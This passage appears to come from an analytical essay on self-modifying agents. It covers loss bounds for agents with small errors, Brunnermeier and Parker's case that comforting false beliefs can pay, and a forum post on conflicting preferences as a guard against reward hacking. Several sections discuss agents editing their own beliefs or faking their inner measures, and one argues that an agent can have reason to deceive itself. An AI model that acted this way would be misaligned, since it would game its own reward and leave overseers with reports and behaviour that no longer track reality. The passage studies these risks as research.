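Any real agent will apply these tests imperfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* examines how much damage small imperfections can do if the agent evaluates changes to itself using its current beliefs and utility function. It studies four imperfections: the agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, have an inaccurate model of its environment, or discount the future too heavily.

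Only the suboptimal choices let losses grow over time. Suppose the agent's choice at the start is within ε of the best one, and it can earn at most 1 per step. By step t, its expected loss from then on can be as high as

min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ).

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss is about 1.7 out of 10 at step 50, and by step 67 the agent can lose everything. Because of discounting, a loss of 1.7 at step 50 counts for only 0.01 at step 1, so a plan to switch to a bad policy at step 50 looks almost as good as the best plan. With γ at 0.5, the agent can lose everything by step 9. These are worst cases, and an agent with small errors may do much better.

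For an agent that optimises perfectly but has an inaccurate model, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

where ε is now the largest error in the probability of any set of next observations. This limit doesn't grow with time, and it is the same whether or not the agent can modify itself. The agent keeps acting on its nearly correct model and rejects modifications that look worse by that model.

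A constant loss can still be large. With γ at 0.9, an error of one percentage point allows a loss of 1.65 out of 10, and an error of ten points allows 9.47. The result also assumes that the error stays below ε, so it doesn't cover an agent that edits the model and makes its errors larger.

### When a false belief pays

The tests treat accuracy as the aim. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, argue that some false beliefs make people better off, because people enjoy looking forward to good things. They define well-being as the average over time of how happy a person is, including the pleasure of anticipation. With one period of anticipation followed by one of results, and no discounting, this is

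well-being = ½ (payoff the person expects) + ½ (payoff the person gets on average).

Optimism makes people expect better results but leads them to make worse decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker show that a small bias usually brings a noticeable gain in comfort for a much smaller loss in results. Suppose a farmer plants a share x of a field with a crop that needs rain, and earns 200x − 100x² if it rains and −100x² if it doesn't. The best share to plant equals the probability of rain, which is actually 50%.

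| Farmer's probability of rain | Payoff the farmer expects | Average payoff | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 36 | 24 | 30 |
| 70% | 49 | 21 | 35 |

Moving from 50% to 60% adds 11 to the payoff the agent expects and takes only 1 from the average payoff. A small bias loses little because decisions close to the best one do almost as well, but doubling the bias quadruples the loss.

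In the running example, an agent that makes itself certain of the first hypothesis expects 10 and gets 5 on average. Its well-being is 7.5, compared with 6 for an honest agent that takes C. A perfect test that didn't reduce the reward would be better still, since the agent would expect 10 and get 10. But if the test reduces the reward by 3, the agent that takes it has a well-being of 7, which is less than the self-deceiving agent's 7.5. An agent that cares only about results would take the test if it reduced the reward by less than 4, whereas one that also enjoys anticipation should prefer the false belief once the reduction is above 2.5. Between 2.5 and 4, the second agent therefore has reason to deceive itself even though the test would lead to better results.

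Brunnermeier and Parker place limits on these beliefs. A person can overestimate the chance of winning a lottery but can't believe they will win without a ticket. An agent without such limits could do worse. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* describes an agent trying to reach a target through a mixture of effort and luck. The best effort would cover half the distance. If the agent can believe whatever is most comforting, it decides that luck will cover the whole distance and makes no effort.

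False beliefs bring a benefit only if anticipation counts as well as final results. Brunnermeier and Parker say that if only final results count, accurate beliefs are best, and that false beliefs never help by changing what the person does. An agent that edits itself on purpose also faces a practical difficulty, because it needs the true probabilities to work out which false belief is best. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid this by assuming that the bias is unconscious, so the person never learns that their beliefs are wrong. A deliberate self-editor would have to keep an accurate model somewhere and ensure that it never looked at that model.

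### Conflicting preferences as protection

A competing source of discomfort might keep an agent from deceiving itself for comfort. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, a forum post from early 2026, asks why people don't satisfy their goals entirely inside their own heads. In its example, Alice wants to be successful but can act only on her own sense of success. She avoids applying to a prestigious university because a rejection would hurt that sense, and applies to a worse one that is sure to accept her. But she also wants to think that her friend sees her as successful, and she feels guilty for not trying. The guilt may lead her to apply to the prestigious university after all.

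Suppose the safe university scores 6 on Alice's sense of success, while applying to the prestigious one scores 10 if she is accepted, with probability 0.3, and 2 if she isn't. Applying to the prestigious university averages 4.4, so she chooses the safe one. If guilt lowers the safe option's score by 2, to 4, she applies to the prestigious one. The post suggests that people's seemingly irrational conflicts are a hedge against any one preference being a bad guide to the world.

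One commenter doubted that people resist deceiving themselves, and thought that when they do resist, it is because they care about doing the real thing. The author agreed that self-deception is the default and said the puzzle is why people don't take it to the point of death. The commenter answered that people don't want to, because they value keeping their inner measures close to what those measures stand for. Another commenter asked whether two goals would just combine into a single utility function. A third questioned the premise, which comes from a theory called active inference. This commenter thought the theory fixes only the deepest preferences, such as those about body temperature, and allows others to change.

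The question about a single utility function is the most serious, because an agent that can fake one inner measure may be able to fake two. Alice's second goal concerns what she believes her friend thinks, so she could satisfy it by avoiding the friend and imagining their admiration. The conflict protects her only if faking one measure makes the other worse, or if faking both is harder than applying. The post has no formal model or experiment showing how often either condition holds. Caring directly about the accuracy of one's measures seems a better safeguard, because it gives Alice a reason to ask her friend what they think.
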